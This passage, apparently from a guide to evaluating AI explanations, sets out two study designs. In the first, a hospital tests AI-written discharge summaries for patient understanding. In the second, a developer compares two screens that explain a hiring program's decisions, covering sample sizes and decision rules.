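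If the summaries are equally good and scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 50 patients per group would give an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 10 percentage points. Patients also rate their confidence in each answer, and a nurse corrects any mistakes before the patients leave. The hospital does not score speed or track eye movements, because patients may be tired or in pain.

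If patients feel better informed by the AI summary but the test cannot rule out a meaningful loss of understanding, the hospital does not adopt the summary. If patients know what to do equally well but are more worried, the hospital changes the wording and tests it again. To claim that the summary prevents mistakes at home, the hospital would have to follow up with patients after they leave.

### A developer choosing between two explanation screens

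A developer has designed two screens that explain a hiring program's decisions to applicants, but can release only one. The claim to be tested is that applicants will be able to tell what would have changed the result. This calls for counterfactual questions, and the developer can easily get the exact answers by changing the application and running the program again. Online workers can stand in for applicants, since most of them will have applied for jobs.

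*SimXAI* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind, in which 30 lay people used two conversational systems that explain an AI's predictions. The researchers recorded how many answers were right, how many turns of conversation each right answer took, and how often people had to rephrase a question. They also collected ratings and asked which system people preferred.

If everyone uses both screens, they can compare them when asked which they prefer, and the developer needs fewer participants. About 34 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation if scores on the two screens correlate at 0.5, compared with 128 people split into two groups. However, people may use what they learned from one screen to answer questions about the other. The developer can avoid this by giving the program a different rule for each screen, and by varying the order of the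 screens and which rule goes with each.

Each person answers 20 questions per screen, including several that the screen cannot answer, which the developer scores separately. If people answer significantly more accurately with one screen, and the advantage could be as large as two questions in 20, the developer releases that screen. If the data rule out a difference that large in either direction, the developer releases the screen that people prefer, since the two are about equally informative. If the result is inconclusive, the developer tests more people before using preference to decide.
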